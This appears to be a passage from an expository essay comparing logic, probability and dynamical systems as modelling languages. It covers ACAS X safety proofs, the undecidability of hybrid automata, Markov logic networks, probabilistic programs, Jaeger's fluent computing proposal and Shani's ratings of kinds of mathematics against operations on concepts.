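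The table has more than 38 million points, too many for a direct proof. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore calculated *safe regions*, the positions and speeds from which an aircraft will avoid a near collision if it follows a given piece of advice (*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2015).

Suppose two aircraft are flying level and head-on at the same height, closing at 800 knots, and one pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 feet a minute. In the model, the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more. At the minimum, the aircraft reaches the advised rate, 25 feet a second, after about 3 seconds, having climbed 39 feet, and is 100 feet up after 5.6 seconds. By then the two aircraft are about 7,500 feet closer together. If the pilot reacts at once, the advice is safe when the aircraft start more than about 8,000 feet apart.

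Jeannin and colleagues wrote a hybrid program for the encounter and proved in KeYmaera that no near collision occurs if all the advice respects the safe regions. They also proved a version in which the pilot takes up to five seconds to respond and may accelerate the wrong way before then. They then compared the regions with the table's advice. Some parts of the table were provably safe, but in other situations following the advice could lead to a near collision, and they reported those situations to the developers.

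Such a mismatch does not always mean ACAS X would fail, because the system can correct its advice a few seconds later. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin and colleagues allowed for later corrections and still found conflicts between the advice and their safety theorem. The comparison was especially useful for preventive advice such as "do not climb".

These proofs assume perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) dropped the straight-line assumption by treating the encounter as a game. They proved that, under stated conditions, the pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near collision, no matter how the intruder turns or changes height within set limits. Some limit is needed because no strategy can guarantee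 escape from a more agile aircraft.

The proofs also took a lot of human work. The ACAS X proof required hundreds of hours of human interaction, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a method for deriving explicit formulas for safe regions automatically. AI is now reducing the work needed for proofs about ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, though their code involves no differential equations.

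### Why no program can settle every case

Proving the thermostat safe required only the right invariant, but no program can decide safety for every hybrid automaton. Alur and colleagues restate safety as *reachability*, so that a system is safe exactly when no run leads from a starting state to a bad one. They prove that reachability is undecidable even for automata whose only continuous variables are clocks, some running twice as fast as others.

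The proof shows that such an automaton can imitate a machine with two counters that can add 1, subtract 1 and test for zero, which is enough to carry out any computation. The automaton stores a count of n as a clock reading of 1/2ⁿ, so adding 1 means halving the reading. To do this, it restarts the clock and a double-speed clock together at a guessed moment. If the double-speed clock shows the old reading when the next cycle begins, the guess was right and the ordinary clock shows half that reading. The automaton can reach a chosen mode exactly when the counter machine halts, and no program can decide whether an arbitrary machine halts.

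In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (1998), Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues studied which hybrid automata have a decidable reachability problem. A program can decide reachability if each variable's rate stays within fixed limits in each mode, the automaton never compares variables with different limits, and it resets a variable whenever that variable's limits change. The problem becomes undecidable if the automaton has even one stopwatch, a clock that it can pause without resetting.

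We can fit the thermostat into the decidable class by replacing its equations with bounds of 0.5 to 0.7 degrees an hour for warming and 1.3 to 1.5 for cooling. The temperature at a switch is always exactly 18 or 20, so resetting it to that value, as the class requires, changes nothing. The 15-minute thermostat switches at whatever the temperature is when it takes a reading, so it falls outside the class, although it is still easy to prove safe.

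Programs can also compute an overestimate of the reachable states. If the overestimate contains no bad state, the system is safe; otherwise, it may or may not be safe. With this method, Alur and colleagues' program took 0.2 seconds to analyse a gas burner whose leaks last at most a second and are at least 30 seconds apart. The result implies that the burner leaks for at most a twentieth of any period of a minute or more.

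### Weighted sentences

Logical induction joins logic to probability through prices for sentences, at a cost that makes it impractical. Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos proposed a more practical combination in 2006, the *Markov logic network*. The modeller writes first-order sentences and gives each one a weight, as in this model of infection in households:

Weight 2: not Infected(x)

Weight 1: Infected(x) and LivesWith(x, y) → Infected(y)

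An *instance* of a sentence is the result of replacing its variables with names. The score of a possible state of affairs is the sum of the weights of the instances that are true in it, and its probability is proportional to e^score. The table shows the result for Ann and Bob, who live together, leaving out instances that are true in every row.

| Infected | True instances of "not infected" | True instances of the contagion sentence | Score | Probability |
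|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.895 |
| Ann only | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.045 |
| Bob only | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.045 |
| Both | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.016 |

Bob's probability of being infected is 0.27 if Ann is infected and 0.05 if she is healthy. In classical logic, the contagion sentence would make Bob's infection certain if Ann is infected. In this model, a situation that violates the sentence is less probable but still possible, and the larger the sentence's weight, the closer the model comes to classical logic.

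The two sentences can describe a household of any size, which a plain Bayesian network cannot do. But a modeller may have to choose new weights for households of a different size. With the current weights, a person living alone has a 0.12 probability of being infected, while Bob, who lives with Ann, has a probability of only 0.06 before we know anything about her. The model thus implies that having a housemate halves the risk. This happens because the contagion sentence favours households where everyone is in the same condition, and under these weights everyone is usually healthy.

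The computation is also expensive. Exact inference is at least as hard as in Bayesian networks, so most users rely on sampling.

### Programs that define distributions

A *probabilistic program* is ordinary code with random choices and observations. Three lines are enough for the question of whether a room is below 18 degrees when a noisy sensor reads 17.5:

T = normal(19, 1)

observe normal(T, 1) = 17.5

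return T < 18

The program draws a temperature from a bell curve centred on 19, updates on the reading using Bayes' rule, and returns the probability that the room is below 18. The answer is 0.36, as in the earlier calculation with the same prior.

Programs bring back composition, because any line can call another program. If the modeller replaced the first line with a simulation of the thermostat's differential equation over a day, the prior would follow from the physics. A program can also draw the number of people in a household at random and loop over them. Since one program can run inference inside another, a modeller can represent nested thoughts like Harold's belief about what Julie wants him to think, a problem Baker and colleagues left open.

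The added expressiveness makes inference harder. The simplest method keeps only the random runs that match the observations, which is as wasteful here as in the two-disease network. If a match means a reading within 0.01 of 17.5, this method keeps about one run in 310, and with two such readings it keeps one in 58,000. Other methods weight the runs instead of discarding them, but none works well for every program. Nathanael Ackerman, Cameron Freer and Daniel Roy proved in 2011 that a computer can sometimes calculate a distribution to any precision but not the conditional probabilities that follow from it.

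### A common account of connection

Each of these combinations has its own rules for putting models together. *Categorical systems theory* is an attempt to find rules that hold for many kinds of system. It uses category theory, which studies objects, the arrows between them and how those arrows combine. A thermostat is represented as a box that takes in a temperature and puts out a heater setting, and a room as a box that takes in a heater setting and puts out a temperature. The diagram connecting them stays the same whether the room follows a differential equation, random jumps or a range of permitted rates.

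It is hard to tell which properties of the parts carry over to the whole. Alur and colleagues combine hybrid automata so that every run of the combined system is also a run of each part. Combining automata this way can only rule out runs, so a safety proof for one part still holds for the whole. But connecting the two magnets modelled on Ashby's homeostat adds a push that neither had alone, so the pair can swing outwards even though each magnet returns to the centre when unconnected.

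*Funded projects*, from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), lists work by David Jaz Myers and Matteo Capucci on a version of the theory that uses *double categories*, which have two kinds of arrow. One kind can represent connections between systems and the other comparisons between them, as when a modeller replaces the room's equation with a range of rates. Both projects belong to ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which set out to develop a "general-purpose modelling language" (ARIA, 2025).

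In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme's director, Nora Ammann, wants a common foundation in which experts can express and combine different modelling languages. She argues that building in differential equations, Markov processes or hybrid automata alone would limit what the programme could model. She calls the choice of category theory for this foundation a bet. The foundation should cover discrete and continuous states, random and deterministic change, and uncertainty with or without probabilities. A specification might then set an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

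The programme is due to end in late 2027. It has moved £18 million from training AI models to its tools, and its applications now focus first on cybersecurity. Those applications mostly concern software, so they will test the foundation's handling of continuous change less than a thermostat would.

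## The argument that no single language suffices

The Safeguarded AI programme aims to connect existing modelling languages. Jaeger ends his survey with a more radical proposal, arguing that logic, probability and dynamical systems each leave out something that a theory of minds and brain-like machines needs, and that mathematicians therefore have to invent another language. These two claims need separate support, because two or three languages may be adequate together even if none is adequate alone.

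### What a theory of computing has to cover

Jaeger wants a theory that would help engineers build computers from any useful physical effect, such as light, magnetism or chemical reactions. Much of this work is *neuromorphic*, meaning the hardware imitates features of the brain. He sets four minimum conditions for calling a physical system a computer: it changes over time, it exchanges information with its surroundings, we can relate its operations to some aspect of human thought, and we can give some account of what they are about.

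Within each language, he separates models of a system's mechanism from models of its thinking, and also asks how the language is used to model the outside world.

| | Logic | Probability | Dynamical systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Programs, Turing machines | Procedures that draw random samples | Differential equations |
| Thinking | Logical sentences | Probability distributions | Attractors, bifurcations and similar patterns |
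| World outside | Sets of objects with relations | Spaces of possible events | Differential equations |

His survey covers almost all the standard theory of logic and programs, but only sampling-based models in probability and only ordinary differential equations in dynamics.

### Logic: reasoning after the observation

Jaeger compares logic and probability theory using the sentence "Peter is male". A logician can write it as Male(Peter) or as Gender(Peter) = Male. In both, Peter, the property and the value all belong to the structure that the sentence describes. In probability theory, Gender is a *random variable*, a function that represents a way of observing people. Peter is a member of the set Ω of possibilities, and "male" is a data value outside that set. Jaeger concludes that probability theory is about how we observe the world, while logic is about "how we reason about an already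 observed world".

A logical model has no part that corresponds to a sensor. Someone has to supply "Cold(room)" and later interpret "On(heater)", and logic does not determine whether they have done either correctly.

Logic also has no term for the time that reasoning takes. Turing remarked that a person calculating with pencil and paper can always stop, forget about the work and come back to it later. This is possible only because the symbols on the paper do not change in the meantime. Digital computers need memory cells with the same permanence, and Jaeger traces much of their power to the engineers who built such cells. Memory in brains is not guaranteed to be this permanent. For example, infants' memory of a waved lid fades.

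McCarthy and Hayes could attach clock readings to situations, so logic can describe events in time. But its account of the reasoner leaves out how long inference takes. For example, a sentence about a falling cup doesn't specify whether the robot will finish its inference before the cup lands.

### Probability: observation without action

In its basic form, probability theory uses random variables to represent the data a reasoner receives from the world, but it has no standard term for how the reasoner's conclusions then affect the world.

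In Jaeger's account of probability, time matters because of sampling. Suppose a chip represents a 30 per cent chance of rain by producing 100 random yes-or-no signals a second. After a tenth of a second, the share of yeses typically differs from 0.3 by about 0.14. After ten seconds, the typical error is about 0.014. The chip's estimate therefore grows more precise over time but is not exact at any instant, whereas a logical reasoner has a complete set of symbols at every step.

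Composition is harder to find. He considers three candidates:

- **Layers.** Some networks have "low" variables for raw sensory data and "high" ones for interpretations. But the network samples all of them in the same way, and the high distributions are not made out of the low ones. The ranking exists only for the designer.
- **Distributions over distributions.** A belief about how biased a coin is governs the belief about the next toss. Models of the mind that use such hierarchies generally do not work by sampling.
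- **Products.** Multiplying two distributions gives a joint distribution for independent quantities. Many real distributions do not split into such factors.

He concludes that composition "has currently no clear analog in sampling-based models of computing". This could mean that mathematicians have yet to develop one. But if the brain computes by sampling, it could also mean that composition is not essential to computing, which would weaken the case for a language that includes it.

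### Differential equations: real time without a theory of meaning

When an engineer builds an electronic circuit to follow a differential equation, one second in the equation is one second on the chip. This helps in controlling a moving limb, but it can be a nuisance. Jaeger's group wanted an analogue chip to classify heartbeats from a live recording, but the heartbeats were too slow for the chip, so the group had to look for slower patterns in the joint activity of many artificial nerve cells.

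Differential equations also deal with observation and action together. Write x for the state of an agent and y for the state of its environment. Then

dx/dt = f(x, O(y)) and dy/dt = g(y, C(x)),

where O(y) is what the agent observes and C(x) is what it does. Watt's governor and its engine fit this form, with the engine's speed as O and the throttle setting as C.

Researchers who model minds as dynamical systems lack a theory of the patterns that their equations produce. They usually look for thoughts in attractors and bifurcations, not in the individual numbers in the equations. Logic and probability each have a standard notation for the things they treat as thoughts, but mathematicians describe attractors partly in plain English and keep discovering new kinds of pattern. Most of what they know concerns systems without input, although a mind receives input all the time.

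Jaeger uses this to argue that a complete theory may be impossible. To call a system a computer, we must be able to interpret its operations as thought. In a dynamical system, its patterns are what we can interpret this way, and engineers want to use any helpful pattern. If the variety of patterns is endless, no finished theory can cover them all.

He does not prove that the variety is endless, and even if it were, that would be less damaging than it sounds. Arithmetic is also unfinished, since no program can decide which of its sentences are theorems, yet mathematicians use it every day. One response he suggests is to accept an open-ended theory and keep exploring.

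The other gap concerns meaning. A logical name stands for an object, and a random variable stands for an observation. A dynamical model uses the same kind of equations for an agent and its environment, and nothing in them specifies what an attractor in the agent stands for. The one-unit network that rests at 0.96 or −0.96 stores one bit, but its equation does not determine whether that bit means "catch" or "avoid". Jaeger calls this "unchartered territory". Virgo and colleagues have since addressed part of the problem by proving when an observer can consistently assign beliefs to a machine's states, but their conditions still allow several assignments.

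### A language for gradual qualitative change

Logic and probability also name qualities, such as Male or Gender, and assume that each stays the same throughout the reasoning. Jaeger thinks this is an obstacle to a general theory, because many of the things people recognise shade into one another.

His example is a person moving in a dark room with small lights attached to the joints. An observer can tell from the lights alone whether the person is walking, running or waltzing, and can recognize a friend from a single short walk. The observer can also focus on one part of the pattern, such as the right arm.

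Suppose the walk gradually turns into a run. A logical predicate Walking(x) has to become false at some moment. A probability of 0.6 for "walking" expresses doubt about which of two fixed categories applies, even if the observer has no doubt about what the person is doing. A differential equation can follow every light through the change but has no term for "walk". Jaeger asks for a language that captures "gradual qualitative change", which would take "gradual" from probability, "qualitative" from logic and "change" from dynamical systems. He does not have such a language and tells his students he hopes one of them will find it.

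The Haken–Kelso–Bunz model of finger-wagging is better evidence that no single language suffices than that a new one is needed. In the model, gradually increasing the speed removes one of two stable patterns, a qualitative change. The model works because Kelso had already found the quantity that distinguishes the patterns, the phase difference between the fingers. Jaeger has no general method for finding such quantities or for building complex patterns out of simpler ones.

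### Fluent computing

Jaeger, Noheda and van der Wiel (2023), in *Toward a formal theory for computing machines*, made a first proposal. They begin with two ways of computing. A pocket calculator that multiplies 6 by 5 translates the numbers into binary, 110 and 101, works through steps such as 110 + 11000 = 11110, and translates the result back into 30. Engineers can describe the same calculation at several levels, from keys to transistors, with an exact translation between levels. A steam-engine governor never finishes a calculation. At the top level its designer might write

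dp/dt = K(d − s),

where p is the valve setting, d the desired speed, s the measured speed and K a constant. Lower levels describe forces and angles, and then the weights and joints of a particular device.

Jaeger and colleagues propose *fluent computing*, which combines the calculator's levels and its way of building wholes from parts with the governor's continuous activity. They want to describe "the structuring of processes", whereas ordinary computer science describes the processing of structures.

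The basic element is an *observer*, which is anything, such as a voltmeter or a nerve cell, that responds to a particular kind of stimulus. Each observer has a fixed *quality*, the kind of stimulus it responds to, and an *activation*, a non-negative number that varies over time. Observers can *bind* into larger ones. For example, a warning device on a fuel tank might multiply the activations of a pressure sensor and a temperature sensor. Activations of 0.5 and 0.8 would then give 0.4, and the device would stay silent if either sensor were at zero.

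Each observer also has a memory, s, and two rules govern how it behaves:

next s = σ(s, activations of its parts)

activation = α(s, activations of the wholes it belongs to).

The function σ brings information up from the parts, and α lets the wholes influence the parts, as when attention makes a nerve cell more responsive. While the system runs, observers can appear, disappear, merge, split, bind and unbind. A modeller could describe the lights in the dark room by binding observers of the legs and arms into one observer for walking and another for running. As the person speeds up, the walking observer would fade and the running observer would grow.

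This proposal is closer to a plan for a language than a finished one. Jaeger and colleagues allow many choices of σ, α and binding operation, and they prove nothing comparable to the completeness of first-order logic. They also concede that two observers with a shared part affect each other indirectly. The model does not specify these effects, which can strongly influence the whole system. In a homeostat, connecting two stable magnets can make both swing outwards for the same reason.

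Each observer in fluent computing also has a quality that never changes, although Jaeger had objected to the assumption that a named quality stays the same. Qualitative change then has to come from a shifting mixture of fixed qualities. That may be good enough, but a modeller can build something similar from a dynamical system with labelled variables.

### Progress since 2023

In *New computing hardware needs a theoretical basis* (University of Groningen, 2023), Jaeger describes the fluent computing paper as a first attempt to show how a theory could be built. *Neuromorphic Programming* (2024) still found no universally accepted abstract model for such hardware. It noted that a modeller could use dynamical systems, logic or some other formalism to describe a chip that changes while it runs.

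More practical progress has come from translating between languages. *From bricks to blueprints* (2025), from Jaeger's research centre CogniGron, describes Madison Cotteret's work on *vector-symbolic architectures*. These represent symbols as long vectors and bind them by combining the vectors, so that a network does not pair the colour of one object with the shape of another. Cotteret uses them to turn a finite state machine into a network whose attractors serve as the machine's states. The resulting networks tolerate noise and run on different kinds of neuromorphic hardware without retraining. Cotteret also extends the approach to continuous quantities, representing them as positions on a circle or a sphere.

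The work uses logic's state machines, ordinary vectors and attractors to supply some of the composition that Jaeger found lacking in dynamical systems. It does not claim to solve neuromorphic computing in general.

### Can a digital computer make the choice unnecessary?

Jaeger grants that a digital computer can simulate every model in his survey, except for real-time behaviour, but the simulation can be very inefficient. According to Jaeger and colleagues, updating the effect of one connection in a digital simulation of a neural network takes hundreds of transistor switches. A *memristor*, a component whose resistance depends on its past, can do the equivalent with one voltage pulse. Digital chips are still efficient enough for many purposes, and they run the neural networks that now prove research-level theorems.

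A better reply to the simulation objection is that the modeller still has to choose a language. A physicist who simulates a steam engine first writes down differential equations and then translates them into a program. The program is a sequence of logical steps, but without the equations the physicist would not have known which steps to write. The objection therefore shows that one kind of machine can be enough, but not which mathematics people need to understand what the machine is simulating.

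### Richer versions of each language

Some of the gaps are specific to the versions of these languages that Jaeger surveyed. The food-truck model adds actions to probability theory, and probabilistic programs restore composition. The drift-diffusion equation adds noise to dynamics, and hybrid automata add discrete modes. Jaeger mentions several wider families but leaves them out to keep the survey manageable.

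His premises are therefore too strong if they concern probability or dynamics as a whole, but they still help show where the repairs come from. A probabilistic program gets its composition from programming languages, which belong on the logical side of his table. A hybrid automaton gets its modes from that side too. The food-truck model has actions but still no measure of real time.

These repairs support the claim that no basic language is adequate alone, but they weaken the case for a new language. A defender of Jaeger could answer that each repair suits a particular kind of problem, and that nobody has a single theory that makes all of them available to an engineer with an unfamiliar material. That is true, but the objection concerns convenience and generality, and a shared framework for combining languages might meet it.

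### Do the languages belong to different levels?

In *The Laws of Thought*, Griffiths argues that symbolic logic, probability theory and neural networks are together enough to explain how mind and brain work, according to The Transmitter's *Tom Griffiths describes how neural networks, logic and probability theory together explain cognition*. He agrees with Jaeger that one framework is not enough, but his account needs no new mathematics. Griffiths et al. (2024) explain that Bayesian models and neural networks need not compete because they lie at different levels of analysis, so a Bayesian model can describe the problem that a neural network solves.

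One example from the book shows how much a model can explain without describing the brain's mechanisms. In 1987 Roger Shepard demonstrated that the probability of generalising from one object to another falls as the distance between them in psychological space grows. American Scientist reports that this law holds for people, rats and pigeons, even though their brains differ greatly.

The languages do not map neatly onto the levels, though, and accounts of the book differ on where logic belongs. A linguistics blog's notice puts it beside Bayes' rule, while the American Scientist review groups rules and symbols with neural networks, as accounts of how the mind represents and processes information. Jaeger's comparison suggests that this is because each language has models of both mechanism and thinking, and so can appear at more than one level.

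Some dynamicists reject the arrangement. In 2010 James McClelland, Linda Smith and others argued, in reply to Griffiths and other Bayesian modellers, that the structures in Bayesian models are sometimes useful abstractions but often misleading, because nothing in the processes that produce thought corresponds to them. On this view, a researcher who starts from the problem a mind solves will look for structures that the mind does not have.

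The evidence that Bayes' rule helps explain neural networks is mixed. Shai and colleagues found a fractal of belief states in a small transformer because they had used Bayes' rule to work out what shape to look for. Griffiths et al. expect Bayesian models to be especially useful for understanding large networks whose training data are secret. But Dai and colleagues examined larger models, and Bayes' rule was a less reliable guide to how those models arrived at their predictions.

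Assigning two languages to different levels also does not resolve conflicts between their predictions about the same behaviour. The field model and the simple Bayesian model, for example, make different predictions about what infants do after a mistaken reach.

### Prediction and the claim that the opposition is false

A pragmatist could avoid the dispute by using whichever language gives the best predictions for their purpose. A repairer would use logic to find the broken heater, and an engineer would use a differential equation to estimate the fuel bill, without either having to decide what a thermostat really is.

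This advice is sensible when several models are already available, but less helpful when all of them fail. Neither the Bayesian nor the dynamic field model of word learning predicted the effect of trial order, and comparing their predictions would not have shown what to add. Jaeger is also concerned with design. An engineer who wants to build a machine from a new material has no data to predict yet, and needs a language for describing machines that do not exist.

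The cognitive scientist Shimon Edelman argued in 2008 that minds are both dynamical and symbolic. Minds are physical, and the laws of physics describe dynamical systems, so minds are dynamical systems. Minds also compute, and on his view computation always involves interpreting one system by means of another, so minds are symbolic too. He thought some mental computations, particularly those involved in communication, need discrete symbols.

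Edelman's argument is effective against anyone who thinks that a differential equation for the brain would refute a symbolic description of thought. Beer and Williams's agent, which has two correct analyses, is a small example of his point. Jaeger can accept this and still want a new language, because two descriptions can both be true of a mind while each omits what the other contains, and he wants the new language to cover those omissions.

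### Thirteen things that people do with concepts

*Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) tests the general claim more systematically. It lists thirteen operations that recur in research on animals, people and AI. For the concept of a zebra, *composition* means combining "horse" and "stripes", *inference* means concluding that a zebra is a herbivore, and *revision* means correcting the concept after learning that an okapi is not a zebra despite its stripes. Shani then rates how directly each of ten kinds of mathematics supports each operation. Support is native if the operation is a standard construction of that mathematics, partial if a modeller can derive it, and absent if the modeller has to bring in something from outside that mathematics.

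| Operation | Logic | Probability | Dynamical systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | native | partial | absent |
| Analogy | partial | partial | absent |
| Categorisation | partial | partial | partial |
| Communication | partial | absent | partial |
| Composition | native | absent | absent |
| Contextualisation | absent | native | native |
| Discrimination | native | partial | partial |
| Generalisation | partial | native | partial |
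| Grounding | absent | native | partial |
| Inference | native | partial | absent |
| Learning | absent | native | native |
| Similarity | absent | partial | partial |
| Revision | absent | native | native |

Here *contextualisation* means that a concept shifts with its surroundings, as in "zebra crossing", and *grounding* means that the concept connects to perception or action. None of the ten kinds of mathematics natively supports more than five operations. Logic, probability and dynamical systems together cover nine operations. Geometry, which represents concepts as points or regions in a space, natively supports analogy, categorisation and similarity. Information theory and game theory natively support communication.

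The ratings match Jaeger's view that logic has no native link to observation, that probability does, and that neither probability nor dynamical systems natively supports composition. They are also more specific than his account. Logic, probability, geometry and either information theory or game theory together natively cover all thirteen operations, and no smaller set does.

Dynamical systems are unnecessary for that set, because probability also has all three operations they natively support. This result reflects the choice of operations, because none of the thirteen concerns how long anything takes, which is what differential equations model best. A list that included reaching for a moving object would give a different result.

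The ratings are also one author's judgements, and some are debatable. Shani rates dynamical systems as supporting revision natively, although the paper concedes that someone has to interpret a changing state as a revised concept. Graphs are rated as supporting revision only partially, because someone has to supply the rule for when to revise. Shani does not claim that the list of operations is complete, or that a language without native support for an operation lacks that operation.

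### One question put to nine kinds of mathematics

Shani also tested nine of the ten kinds of mathematics, all except game theory, on categorisation. Each supplied a procedure for sorting up to 952 everyday items into categories, which Shani compared with the categories people had used. Three of the procedures learned from examples labelled with the human categories and were tested on other items. The rest grouped the items without any labels.

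The accuracy column uses the best possible pairing of groups with human categories. The other score measures agreement about which items belong together, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

| Mathematics | Procedure | Learned from labels | Accuracy | Agreement above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | Fit a classifier that minimises errors | yes | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Probability | Fit a bell curve to each category | yes | 0.80 | 0.67 |
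| Geometry | Group nearby points | no | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Logic | Find necessary and sufficient features | yes | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Graphs | Group items linked by short paths | no | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Dynamical systems | Group items that stay close during a network's training | no | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Information theory | Merge groups with the least loss of information | no | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Algebra | Group items by shared sets of features | no | 0.39 | 0.19 |
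| Category theory | Group items with similar positions in a network of words | no | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Shani warns against reading this as a ranking. The labels gave optimisation and probability a large advantage. The procedures also used different information about the items, and the feature lists needed for logic covered only 722 of the items.

Among the six procedures without labels, geometry and graphs did best. They are the only two kinds of mathematics with native support for categorisation in Shani's table, and Shani takes this as a sign that native support predicts performance. Geometry led by a reasonable margin, but graphs were only about one percentage point more accurate than dynamical systems and information theory.

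The procedures also represent their languages only loosely. The dynamical one averages distances between items over 56 stages of a neural network's training. It contains no differential equation, and nobody checked whether an item was near an attractor, so a poor score for it is weak evidence about dynamical systems as a modelling language.

The procedures disagreed most on "crowbar", which people had classed as a carpenter's tool. Four procedures that used a language model's vectors put it among the birds, because the vector for "crowbar" was close to the vector for "crow". These four used different kinds of mathematics but made the same mistake because they started from the same vectors. Procedures that used lists of features put "crowbar" among the weapons. For this item, the choice of data mattered more than the choice of mathematical language.
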